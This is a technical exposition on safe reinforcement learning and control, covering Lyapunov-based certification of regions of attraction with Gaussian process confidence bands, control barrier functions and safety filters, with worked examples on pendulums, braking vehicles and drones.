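### Checking infinitely many states on a grid

A computer can evaluate $U_n$ at only finitely many states, so the required amount in step 2 has to cover the states in between. Suppose every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and let $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the policy. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It also changes the action, so $V$ at the next state changes by at most $L_VL_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The condition at each grid point is therefore

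$$U_n(x,\pi(x))<V(x)-L_V\big(L_f(1+L_\pi)+1\big)\tau .$$

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if all grid points in a level set meet this condition, the whole level set lies in the true region of attraction. With probability at least $1-p$, this result holds for all rounds of learning simultaneously, where $p$ is the failure probability the designer chose for the confidence bands.

The correction can be large. In the scalar example with $V=x^2$ and $g$ between 1.1 and 1.3, the constants for $|x|\le3.33$ are $L_V=6.67$, $L_f=1.3$ and $L_\pi=0.7$, so the correction is $21.4\,\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, the grid condition holds only for $|x|$ between 1.14 and 3.03. Closer to the goal, $V$ is too small to fall by the required amount, so the initial safe policy has to cover the inner region.

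Most of this loss comes from using the steepest slope of $V$ everywhere. Near a state $x$, the slope is only about $2|x|$. With such local constants, the condition holds from 0.11 to 3.17 on the same grid. Berkenkamp and co-authors used local constants for $V$ in their experiments because this made exploration much faster, and they state that using them does not affect the guarantee. This is correct if each constant is valid for the whole grid cell and for all possible next states from it.

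### What the theorems assume

The grid argument fails if the dynamics or the policy is discontinuous. The check would miss a patch of ice narrower than the grid spacing, or a contact that suddenly changes the force on a robot's leg. The Lipschitz constants must also be known, since underestimating them makes the correction too small.

The second assumption is that, with probability at least $1-p$, the confidence bands contain the true dynamics at all states and actions after any number of measurements. Suppose a badly calibrated model narrowed $g$ to between 1.18 and 1.22 when the true value was 1.3. The algorithm would then certify states up to 4.55, but a system starting at 3.5 would diverge even at full input.

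To construct valid bands, the 2017 paper assumes that the error has bounded complexity. The measure of complexity is the norm of $d$ in a space of functions defined by the kernel, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly relative to the kernel's length scale. With the squared-exponential kernel from the first section, a function that goes from 1 to $-1$ over three length scales has a norm of at least 1.4. If it does so over a tenth of a length scale, the norm is at least 20. If the norm is at most $B$ and the measurement noise has scale $s$, the bands are valid with

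$$\beta_n=B+4s\sqrt{I_n+1+\ln(1/p)},$$

where $I_n$ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided about $d$. Without a bound $B$, the designer does not know how wide to make the bands.

The algorithm also takes $V$ as given and can certify only level sets of $V$. If $V$ has the wrong shape, the certified region stays small however much data the learner collects. In *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction*, Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption for a fixed system. They use measurements and known Lipschitz bounds to describe all the dynamics consistent with the data. A linear program then searches for a piecewise linear $V$ that decreases under all of these dynamics.

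The state must be fully observed so that the controller can check whether it is inside the level set, and so that the Gaussian process can be fitted to measurements taken at known states. If the controller only has an estimate of the state, the certificate needs an extra margin for the estimation error.

The theory also assumes the dynamics are deterministic and unchanging, with noise only in the measurements. A random gust of wind could push the system out of a certified region. For random disturbances, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) replaces the region of attraction with a set from which the system reaches the goal with some probability. A lasting change, such as a road becoming wet, is harder to handle because the old measurements then describe a different system. The theoretical version of the 2017 algorithm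 never widens a confidence interval once it has narrowed, so it could not correct itself after such a change.

A further theorem, on exploration, compares the algorithm with an ideal learner that starts from the same safe set and knows $V$ at the next state to within $\varepsilon$ for every state-action pair it can safely try. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has found at least as many safe pairs as this learner. But the theorem assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy in every round, which is computationally intractable, and can reach any state in the certified region. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

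### Two simulated pendulums

Both papers tested their methods on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. In the 2016 test by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the pendulum weighed 0.15 kg, and its motor was too weak to recover from a tilt of more than 30 degrees. The nominal model was linear, ignored friction and underestimated the mass by 0.05 kg. The region of attraction computed from this model included states from which the true pendulum falls. The learner started with a safe set of tilts up to 5 degrees and angular velocities up to 10 degrees per second in either direction. After 100 measurements, its certified region lay inside the true region of attraction but was noticeably smaller, partly because of the grid correction.

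In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues again used a linear nominal model of the pendulum with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly and had a small region of attraction. Their algorithm then trained a neural network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction. The new policy balanced the pendulum much better than the first, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

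This test favours the method because the system has only two state variables, and the wrong mass and missing friction produce a smooth error, which suits a Gaussian process. The experimenters also knew the true dynamics, so they could compare the certified region with the real one, which would be much harder on a physical machine.

### How wide the confidence bands need to be

The experiments used narrower bands than the theory requires. In the 2016 analysis, the half-width of the band is $\sigma_n$ times a multiplier of $\sqrt{2B+300\,I_n\ln^3(n/p)}$. After 100 measurements with $p=0.05$, this multiplier exceeds 360 even if $I_n$ is 1. The experiment used 2. The 2017 formula for $\beta_n$ gives much narrower bands, but the experimenters still found them too conservative and again set the multiplier to 2. They note that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state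 separately, whereas the proof needs it to hold at all states jointly.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured how often this shortcut fails. The study generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the band somewhere in 27 percent of the data sets on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. The test was demanding because all the data came from a quarter of the interval on which the band was checked, but a learner that enlarges its safe region also relies on the band beyond its data. The study then ran SafeOpt, a related algorithm designed to tune parameters while avoiding unsafe values, 10,000 times on one such function, and it tried an unsafe value in 2,862 of the runs.

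The correct formula requires a value for $B$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot currently derive one from what they usually know about a machine. They propose relying instead on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, because both have a physical meaning. For example, an engineer may know how quickly a force can change with speed. They then use the Gaussian process only to suggest which experiments are worth trying, so a badly chosen multiplier can slow learning but not make it unsafe.

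Another approach is to estimate $B$ from data. But finite data can only underestimate it, since the true function may vary more between measurements than the simplest function that fits them. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, compute the norm of this simplest fit for increasingly dense sets of points and extrapolate to the limit. They show how fast the norm converges if the function is smooth enough. But the method needs noise-free values from anywhere in the domain, which a learner confined to a small safe region cannot collect. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead deliberately overestimates the norm during learning and proves a safety theorem for the resulting algorithm.

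Other recent work improves the bands but still needs prior information about the error. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive tight bands for errors with several components. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces the computation and keeps the band valid, but requires the same bound $B$. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) reports tests in which the error bounds held for all 200 repeated data sets. The complexity bound in these tests was estimated from the simulation model that generated the data, so they do not cover the case where this bound is wrong.

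### Recalibrating the bands on held-out data

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, check their bands against data the model has not seen. Like the 2017 algorithm, their method combines a nominal model with a Gaussian process for its error. The nominal model is linear, and $V$ is the corresponding quadratic function. At each step, the controller looks for an action that decreases $V$ even for the worst error in the band and is as close as possible to a linear controller's action.

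The first test system had two states and a quadratic error. With the squared-exponential kernel, bands meant to contain 95 percent of the test points contained only 34 percent. A rougher kernel reached 74.5 percent, and a quadratic kernel, which matched the true error exactly, reached 100 percent. To correct this, Tonini and colleagues propose multiplying the standard deviation by a constant large enough for the bands to contain at least 95 percent of held-out points.

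Over twelve rounds of learning, the certified set grew by 27.7 percent without any violation. But in the first three rounds, the nominal 95 percent bands contained only 37 percent of the test points, so the certificate alone cannot explain why those rounds were safe. A simulated process with three connected water tanks also stayed within its limits for about 2,000 seconds.

Recalibration corrects the average coverage at the held-out points, but the theorem requires coverage at all states, including unvisited ones. The optimisation also lets the controller violate the decrease condition, at a penalty, if no available input satisfies it. Among other limitations, Tonini and colleagues note that their guarantee covers individual steps and does not account for risk that accumulates over a trajectory.

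The exact Gaussian process was also too slow for controlling the tanks. With 200 data points, it took 66.5 seconds per query, but the controller had to act every second. An approximation that summarises the data with 30 points took 0.026 seconds, and its bands contained 94.3 percent of the test points overall. For the second tank alone, coverage fell from 100 to 83 percent.

### The number of grid points

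The grid is an even greater obstacle to using the 2017 algorithm on complex machines. With 100 cells per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs $100^2=10^4$ grid points. A quadrotor has 12 state variables, for its position, orientation and the corresponding velocities, and needs $100^{12}=10^{24}$. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 32 million years. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The check need not run in real time, since a certified policy stays safe while the computer works on the next one, but a grid of this size is still too large to check.

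A finer grid is necessary only where the decrease condition nearly fails, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest adapting the cell size. Newer verification programs do something similar. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one that computes bounds on the condition over a block of states. If the bounds determine whether the condition holds throughout the block, the program discards the block. Otherwise, it splits the block and tries again. Graphics processors can handle many blocks in parallel. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) compares this program with its own verifier on systems with up to eight states.

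Verification remains difficult for systems with 12 states. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) reports verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with the older program dReal on systems with two states. With six states, most results could be confirmed only by testing. The paper also estimates a region of attraction for a quadrotor with 12 states, but its verifier performs poorly in higher dimensions. The equations of motion were known in all these tests. A learner that models the dynamics with a Gaussian process would also have to bound the model's uncertainty over each block and repeat the verification as the data change.

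*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by giving up the stability guarantee. Its algorithm draws a finite number of complete dynamics models from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to keep its expected cost below a tightened budget in each one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real system, the expected cost on the real system stays within the original budget in every episode of learning.

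The curse of dimensionality returns in the number of samples that the proof requires. With $q$ state variables and failure probability $p$, this number is at least about

$$\ln(1/p)\,e^{qB^2/2}.$$

For $B=3$ and $p=0.05$, the bound is about 24,000 samples with two state variables and $8\times10^{23}$ with 12, which is almost the number of points on the quadrotor's grid. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

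For larger problems, they replace the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks trained on the same data, but the proof no longer applies. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car, using 45 numbers to describe its recent motion. The car learned first from recorded real trajectories and then while driving. In three repetitions, it earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed within its cost limit. Enforcing the limit only for the networks' average prediction led to higher costs during training.

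## Building a barrier function from a system model

A Lyapunov function $V$ restricts the system more than safety requires, because it rules out even safe moves that raise $V$. This severely limits an agent that needs to explore. A barrier function $h$ keeps the system inside a safe set but lets it move freely within the set. The constructions below assume the nominal model is exact, and some of them can fail even when it is.

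### The barrier condition

Suppose the safe set is all states with $h(x)\ge0$, where $h$ is smooth. In the 1940s Mitio Nagumo proved that such a set is forward invariant exactly when $\dot h\ge0$ everywhere on its boundary, provided the gradient of $h$ is not zero there. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates to verify systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Their condition, and several that followed, did not allow $h$ to fall at all, so the system could never get closer to the boundary than it already was.

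Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed this. In its simplest form, their condition is

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

If $h$ is a distance in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, $h$ may fall at up to 10 m/s when it equals 10, but only at 1 m/s when it equals 1. On the boundary it may not fall at all. To prove forward invariance, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate along a trajectory:

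$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t}h\big)=e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h+\alpha h\big)\ge0 .$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}h(x_t)$ never decreases, so $h(x_t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(x_0)$, which is nonnegative if the system starts in the safe set. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan) uses a similar comparison argument to remove Nagumo's assumption about the gradient. If the condition also holds outside the safe set, $h$ rises towards zero there. A system that noise has pushed out of the set therefore moves back towards it, as *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) points out.

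The discrete-time version is

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le1 .$$

If the initial state is safe, applying the condition $h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)h(x_t)$ repeatedly gives $h(x_t)\ge(1-\eta)^t h(x_0)\ge0$. According to *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a smaller $\eta$ keeps the state further from the boundary. With $\eta=1$, the next state only has to be safe. For the scalar system $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ with the safe set $|x|\le3$ and $h=3-|x|$, the condition at $x=2$ allows actions up to 0.6 if $\eta=1$, but only up to 0.1 if $\eta=0.5$.

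### The safety filter

In most mechanical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, a property that engineers call control-affine:

$$\dot x=f_0(x)+f_1(x)\,u .$$

For a robot arm, $f_0$ contains the effects of gravity and momentum, and $f_1$ describes how strongly each motor accelerates each joint. By the chain rule,

$$\dot h(x,u)=\phi_0(x)+\phi_1(x)\,u,\qquad \phi_0=\nabla h\cdot f_0,\quad \phi_1=\nabla h\cdot f_1 .$$

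At any given state, the computer can evaluate $\phi_0$, $\phi_1$ and $h$, which makes the barrier condition a linear inequality in $u$. If a learned policy proposes the action $u_0$, the safety filter solves

$$\min_u\;\|u-u_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_0(x)+\phi_1(x)\,u\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

This is a quadratic program, a convex problem for which fast solvers exist. Without input limits, the solution has a simple formula. The filter leaves $u_0$ unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise makes the smallest sufficient correction:

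$$u=u_0-\frac{\phi_0+\phi_1u_0+\alpha h}{\|\phi_1\|^2}\,\phi_1^\top .$$

The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues reports that controllers based on quadratic programs have run 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale cars. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions on an F-16 jet. The filter needs no information about the reward or the policy's training, but it does need the model, because $f_0$ and $f_1$ appear in the condition. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) lists this dependence and the difficulty of finding a suitable $h$ as limitations.

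In discrete time, the condition depends on the value of $h$ at the next state, which is rarely linear in the action. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, show that the filter must then solve a nonlinear program, which reduces to a problem with quadratic constraints under certain conditions.

### Braking before a wall

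The vehicle from the first section has distance $p$ to the wall, speed $v$ and deceleration $u\le a$. It must keep $p\ge0$, but the obvious choice $h=p$ fails because its derivative, $\dot h=-v$, does not contain the action. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the condition reduces to $v\le p$, in metres and seconds. At $p=15$ m and $v=10$ m/s, it holds for any action the policy proposes, so the filter does not intervene. If the vehicle continues at this speed, the condition first fails just inside 10 m. With $a=5$ m/s², the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, so by then it cannot stop before the wall.

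A better choice subtracts the braking distance:

$$h=p-\frac{v^2}{2a},\qquad \dot h=-v+\frac{v}{a}\,u .$$

Now the action appears, and for $v>0$ the barrier condition becomes

$$u\ge a\Big(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\Big).$$

Equivalently, the permitted acceleration is at most $a(\alpha h/v-1)$. At $p=15$ m and $v=10$ m/s, the braking distance is 10 m, so $h=5$ m, and with $\alpha=1$ the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s². On the boundary, where $h=0$, it requires the full 5 m/s². The required braking never exceeds $a$ inside the safe set, so the brakes can always meet the condition. At $p=30$ m and the same speed, the lower bound on $u$ is $-5$ m/s², so the vehicle may speed up.

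Suppose the policy always commands acceleration, and the filter applies only the minimum braking required. Starting from $p=15$ m, the braking rises from 2.5 to about 3.9 m/s², then eases off as the vehicle slowly approaches the wall. A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention. With $\alpha=5$, the filter would still let the vehicle accelerate at 15 m, but would have to brake harder later. With $\alpha=0.5$, it would brake at 3.75 m/s² immediately.

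The continuous-time proof assumes that the filter updates its action continuously. If the computer held the first command of 2.5 m/s² for 1.2 seconds, the vehicle would be 4.8 m from the wall, moving at 7 m/s, and would need 4.9 m to stop. At hundreds of updates per second, the error is far smaller, but a strict proof has to account for this error or use the discrete-time condition.

The same formula works for steering. To keep a car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane, Ames and colleagues take the distance to the edge of the permitted band and subtract $\dot y^2/(2a_{\max})$, where $\dot y$ is the sideways speed and $a_{\max}$ the largest sideways acceleration. These examples are simple enough to solve by hand, but for more complicated machines engineers use several general constructions.

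### Higher-order barriers

A higher-order barrier keeps the simple choice $h=p$ and differentiates until the action appears. Engineers call the number of derivatives required the relative degree, which is two here. The designer defines a second function and imposes the barrier condition on it:

$$\psi=\dot h+\alpha_1h,\qquad \dot\psi\ge-\alpha_2\psi .$$

The condition keeps $\psi$ nonnegative, so $\dot h\ge-\alpha_1h$, which keeps $h$ nonnegative. The argument requires both functions to be nonnegative at the start, and *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the method makes only the set where both are nonnegative invariant. For the vehicle, $\psi=\alpha_1p-v$, so it must start with $v\le\alpha_1p$.

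The method requires only derivatives of the model, and the filter remains a quadratic program. Ames and colleagues describe how to choose the constants with standard methods from linear control. They also apply the method to a simulated robot walking on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres causes a fall. The constraint is on the foot's position, while the motors control its acceleration.

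The weakness is that nothing in this construction takes account of the actuation limit. For the vehicle, the condition works out as

$$u\ge(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,v-\alpha_1\alpha_2\,p .$$

With both constants equal to 1, a vehicle 12 m away and moving at 10 m/s would have to brake at 8 m/s². It can't do this with $a=5$, although it could stop within 10 m. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) addresses such conflicts by scaling down the terms that correspond to $\alpha_1h$ and $\alpha_2\psi$. In the example, the required braking never exceeds $\alpha_1v$ as long as $h$ and $\psi$ are nonnegative, so $\alpha_1=0.25$ keeps it within the 5 m/s² limit at speeds up to 20 m/s. But the vehicle must then stay at least 40 m away at 10 m/s, which is four times its braking distance.

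### Backup controllers

A second construction starts from a fixed emergency policy, such as full braking, and asks what would happen if the system switched to it now. Let $h_0(x)\ge0$ describe the states the designer accepts, and let $x_\tau$ be the state after following the backup policy for a time $\tau$ from $x$. The barrier function is the worst value along the way:

$$h(x)=\min_{\tau\ge0}\,h_0(x_\tau).$$

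If this trajectory stays acceptable from $x$, it also stays acceptable from every later state on it, so the system never leaves the safe set under the backup policy. For the vehicle, $h_0=p$ and the backup policy is full braking. The distance is smallest when the vehicle stops, which gives $h=p-v^2/(2a)$ again. The actuation limit needs no separate treatment because the backup policy stays within it.

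Because a computer can simulate only a finite horizon $T$, the trajectory must end within that horizon in a small backup set that the backup policy is known never to leave. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* suggests using regions of attraction obtained from Lyapunov functions as backup sets. The computer also checks the trajectory only at intervals, so the state could become unacceptable between two checks. To prevent this, the paper requires $h$ to exceed half the interval times the largest rate at which the acceptable-state function can change. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, with checks every tenth of a second, this margin is about one metre.

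The filter also needs the gradient of $h$, which describes how the worst value changes with the starting state. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, computing the gradient adds 144 equations to the simulation's 12, and the computer has to solve them at every update. The minimum is also not smooth where the worst moment switches from one time to another. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation.

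The size of the safe set depends on the backup policy. If the vehicle's backup policy used only half the braking force, the vehicle would need 20 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 10 m. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compare the method with alternatives that need more computation and find that a good backup policy gives a set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the action appears in the first derivative of $h$, so no higher-order construction is necessary.

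### Reachability computation

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set by considering every policy instead of a single backup:

$$W(x)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,h_0(x_t).$$

If $W(x)$ is negative, no policy can keep the system acceptable from $x$. Otherwise, the best policy keeps $W$ from falling, so $W$ satisfies the barrier condition wherever it is smooth. In discrete time, a computer can find $W$ by starting with $W_0=h_0$ and repeating

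$$W_{k+1}(x)=\min\Big\{h_0(x),\;\max_u W_k\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. Take $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ with $|u|\le1$, and suppose the designer accepts states with $|x|\le8$. After one round, the set of states with $W_k\ge0$ has shrunk to $|x|\le7.5$, because the system can return to $|x|\le8$ only from there. After two rounds it is $|x|\le7.08$, and the limit is $|x|\le5$. If the designer stops after three rounds, the set still contains states that are safe for three steps but doomed later.

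The computer stores $W$ on a grid of states, which suffers from the curse of dimensionality, like the grid in the previous section. Derajić (2026) adds in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the calculation is too slow to repeat whenever a moving robot sees new obstacles. Sum-of-squares programming can avoid the grid for polynomial systems, as it does for Lyapunov functions, but the set it finds may be smaller than the largest safe set.

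### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not need a formula for $h$. At each step, it searches for a sequence of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, that keeps all predicted states acceptable, and that ends in a terminal set where a known policy is safe forever. The system applies the first action, and the filter plans again. If the model is exact, a system that starts with a valid plan stays safe, because the rest of the old plan, followed by one action of the terminal policy, is always a valid plan for the next step.

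This makes full use of the actuators, but the filter has to solve a larger problem at every step. For nonlinear systems the problem is usually not convex, so the solver may fail to find a plan that exists, and the filter must keep the previous plan as a backup. The horizon must also be long enough for the system to reach the terminal set. If that set contains only states in which the vehicle is stationary, a vehicle at 10 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs a horizon of at least two seconds. With a one-second horizon, the filter would find no plan even on an empty road. A larger terminal set from reachability analysis allows shorter horizons, and Derajić uses it partly for this purpose.

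Designers can also add the discrete-time barrier condition to each predicted step, as in *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021). This encourages the system to keep away from the boundary early on, but a fixed decay rate $\eta$ may rule out every plan. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a variant in which the optimiser chooses the rate together with the action, with a penalty for departing from a reference value. Changing the rate does not affect safety if it stays between 0 and 1, but it makes no difference on the boundary, where $h$ is zero.

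### When no safe action exists

Even with a perfect model, a filter can fail because no available action meets its conditions. The simplest cause is an $h$ that ignores the actuation limit. For example, the common driving rule of keeping a 1.8-second gap suggests $h=p-1.8v$ for the vehicle. The filter can constrain the action because it appears in $\dot h=-v+1.8u$. But at 20 m/s the boundary is 36 m from the wall, where the condition requires braking at 11.1 m/s². With a maximum of 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 40 m to stop, so it will crash from a state that the designer labelled safe.

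Ames and colleagues used this rule in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where a car follows a slower one. Without force limits, the car kept its distance but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then derived barrier functions that account for the available force. In 2016, they said that how to design barriers under input limits was still an open question for systems that need higher-order barriers. Backup controllers are one answer, but they require a suitable backup policy.

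Barrier functions that are each valid alone can also conflict. Suppose a drone flies towards a corner at 10 m/s towards each of two perpendicular walls, and its total acceleration is limited to 5 m/s². For each wall separately, $h_i=p_i-v_i^2/10$ is a correct barrier function, where $p_i$ is the distance to the wall and $v_i$ is the speed towards it. If both walls are 10 m away, each barrier requires braking at 5 m/s² along its own axis. Doing both at once would take 7.1 m/s², so the drone can avoid either wall but not both. A joint design would limit the braking along each axis to 3.5 m/s² and keep the drone at least 14.1 m from both walls at this speed.

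Safety can also conflict with the task. Ames and colleagues combine a barrier condition and a Lyapunov condition in one quadratic program, which can violate the Lyapunov condition at a penalty, so the system stays safe but may never reach its goal. Suppose a controller always steers a robot straight towards a goal behind a long wall. The filter removes the motion towards the wall, and the remaining motion carries the robot along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where it stops. If something nudges the robot sideways, it returns to the same point. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem.

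### Constraints without a barrier

Some constraints have no barrier function because no policy can satisfy them for long. In the scalar system with $g=1.2$, suppose the designer wants to keep $x$ between 6 and 8. As before, any state above 5 grows even with full input, and a state that starts at 6 passes 8 at the seventh step. No part of the range is forward invariant under any policy, so no choice of $h$ gives a barrier function.

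In other cases the set is safe but the chosen $h$ does not satisfy the barrier condition. Ames and colleagues give the example

$$\dot x_1=-\tfrac12x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1^3+1,\qquad h=x_2-x_1^2 ,$$

for which $\dot h=x_1h+1$. On the boundary $\dot h=1$, so the system never leaves the safe set. But at any positive value of $h$, a sufficiently negative $x_1$ makes $h$ fall as fast as one likes. No $\alpha$ can cover all these states, even if an arbitrary increasing function of $h$ replaces $\alpha h$. This can happen only because the safe set is unbounded. For closed and bounded sets that are forward invariant, they prove that such a function always exists, provided the gradient of $h$ is not zero on the boundary.

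Higher-order barriers can fail at isolated states. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example where the action's coefficient in the second derivative is $-z_1$, where $z_1$ is a state variable. At $z_1=0$, the action has no effect on that derivative, and the paper shows that no choice of the functions corresponding to $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ satisfies the condition.

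### States that the barrier does not constrain

A filter can also satisfy its condition forever while another part of the system goes out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this with three state variables:

$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=u,\qquad \dot x_3=3x_1+x_2+\kappa x_3 .$$

The constraint is $x_1\ge0$. Since the action appears only in the second derivative of $x_1$, they use a higher-order barrier with $\alpha_1=2$ and $\alpha_2=3$. The filter keeps both $x_1$ and $\psi=2x_1+x_2$ nonnegative, so $3x_1+x_2=x_1+\psi$ is nonnegative too. If $\kappa=1$, this means that

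$$\dot x_3\ge x_3 .$$

Once $x_3$ is positive, it grows at least exponentially, whatever action the policy outputs. Starting at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. If $\kappa=-1$, $x_3$ tends to decay by itself, and in the simulation it settled at 3.75.

Without the filter, the original controller stabilised the system in both cases. The filter intervened even when that controller would have kept $x_1$ nonnegative, because the controller let $x_1$ fall faster than the barrier condition allows. The filter met its specification but made the machine unstable.

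Choi and colleagues call the variables that $h$ and its derivatives leave undetermined the internal state. They derive conditions under which at least one policy both meets the barrier condition and keeps the internal state bounded. They call these "minimum phase" conditions, after a related concept in control theory. For a linear system with one input, the conditions hold only if the internal state is stable on its own. They can hold in more cases for nonlinear systems, because the barrier's nonnegative quantities can sometimes steer the internal state.

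In a simulated example, the filter had to keep a pole on a cart within 60 degrees of upright. A basic filter did so, but the cart drifted away. Choi and colleagues then designed a policy that used the pole's angle to bring the cart back. The cart still drifted when both barrier constants were 2, because the angle responded too slowly, but all the variables stayed bounded when both were 10. In another version, the controller could use a motor at the pole's joint as well as push the cart. Adding a Lyapunov condition for the cart's position and speed to the quadratic program stopped the drift, and the pole still reached its target angle.

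These results assume unlimited inputs, and Choi and colleagues note that input limits can make it harder to stabilise the internal state. A designer can include a limit on every state variable in the safe set, so that a system that stays in the set cannot diverge. But each new limit adds a condition that the same actuators have to meet, as with the drone and its second wall.

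## Training a reinforcement learner through a barrier filter

A safety filter works with any policy, even an untrained one, so an engineer can place the filter between the learner and the machine from the first training step. If the barrier condition is correct, the machine stays safe while the policy improves. But the learner observes the results of actions that its policy did not choose, which can slow or stop learning.

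### Which action gets the credit

The previous section's vehicle, 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more when $\alpha=1$. An untrained policy proposes $u_0=-1$, which would speed the vehicle up, so the filter applies $u=2.5$ instead. The vehicle moves to its next state and the learner receives a reward. The learning update must credit this result to either the proposed action, $-1$, or the executed action, 2.5.

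Most algorithms for continuous actions are actor-critic methods. They train a policy (the actor) and a critic $Q(x,u)$, which estimates the long-run reward after action $u$ in state $x$, and they shift the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The critic estimates the value of proposing an action, including the filter's effect, if the learner records the proposed action $u_0$, and the value of executing an action if it records the executed action $u$. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's actions, must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other controllers' actions, so they may record either.

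Engineers combine the learner and the filter in four main ways. The simplest is to train without a filter and add it before deployment. Training then includes crashes, and the finished policy has never been trained with the filter's corrections. It may keep proposing actions that violate a constraint while the filter keeps correcting them, which produces rapid oscillations known as chattering. The second way is to treat the filter as part of the environment, record the policy's proposed actions and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. The third, more elaborate way is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then rates the executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter to compute how each policy parameter affects them. The fourth is to train a separate network to predict the corrections and add them to the proposed action before it reaches the filter.

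### Action aliasing

In the example, the filter turns proposals of $-1$, 0 and 2 into the same braking of 2.5 m/s², so all three lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When the action has several components, the filter moves an unsafe proposal at right angles onto the boundary of the safe actions. All unsafe proposals along that perpendicular line end up at the same point. Where two constraints meet at a corner, the filter moves a wedge of proposals to that corner.

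Suppose the best action in this state is to brake at 3 m/s², and the policy proposes $-1$. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns the same value to every proposal below 2.5. Its slope there is zero, so the algorithm has no direction in which to adjust the policy. If the filter is a layer of the policy, the critic is not flat, but the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u_0}=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial u}\cdot\frac{\partial u}{\partial u_0},$$

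and the last factor is zero for every proposal below 2.5. With several action components, only the part of the signal at right angles to the boundary disappears, so the policy can still improve along the boundary.

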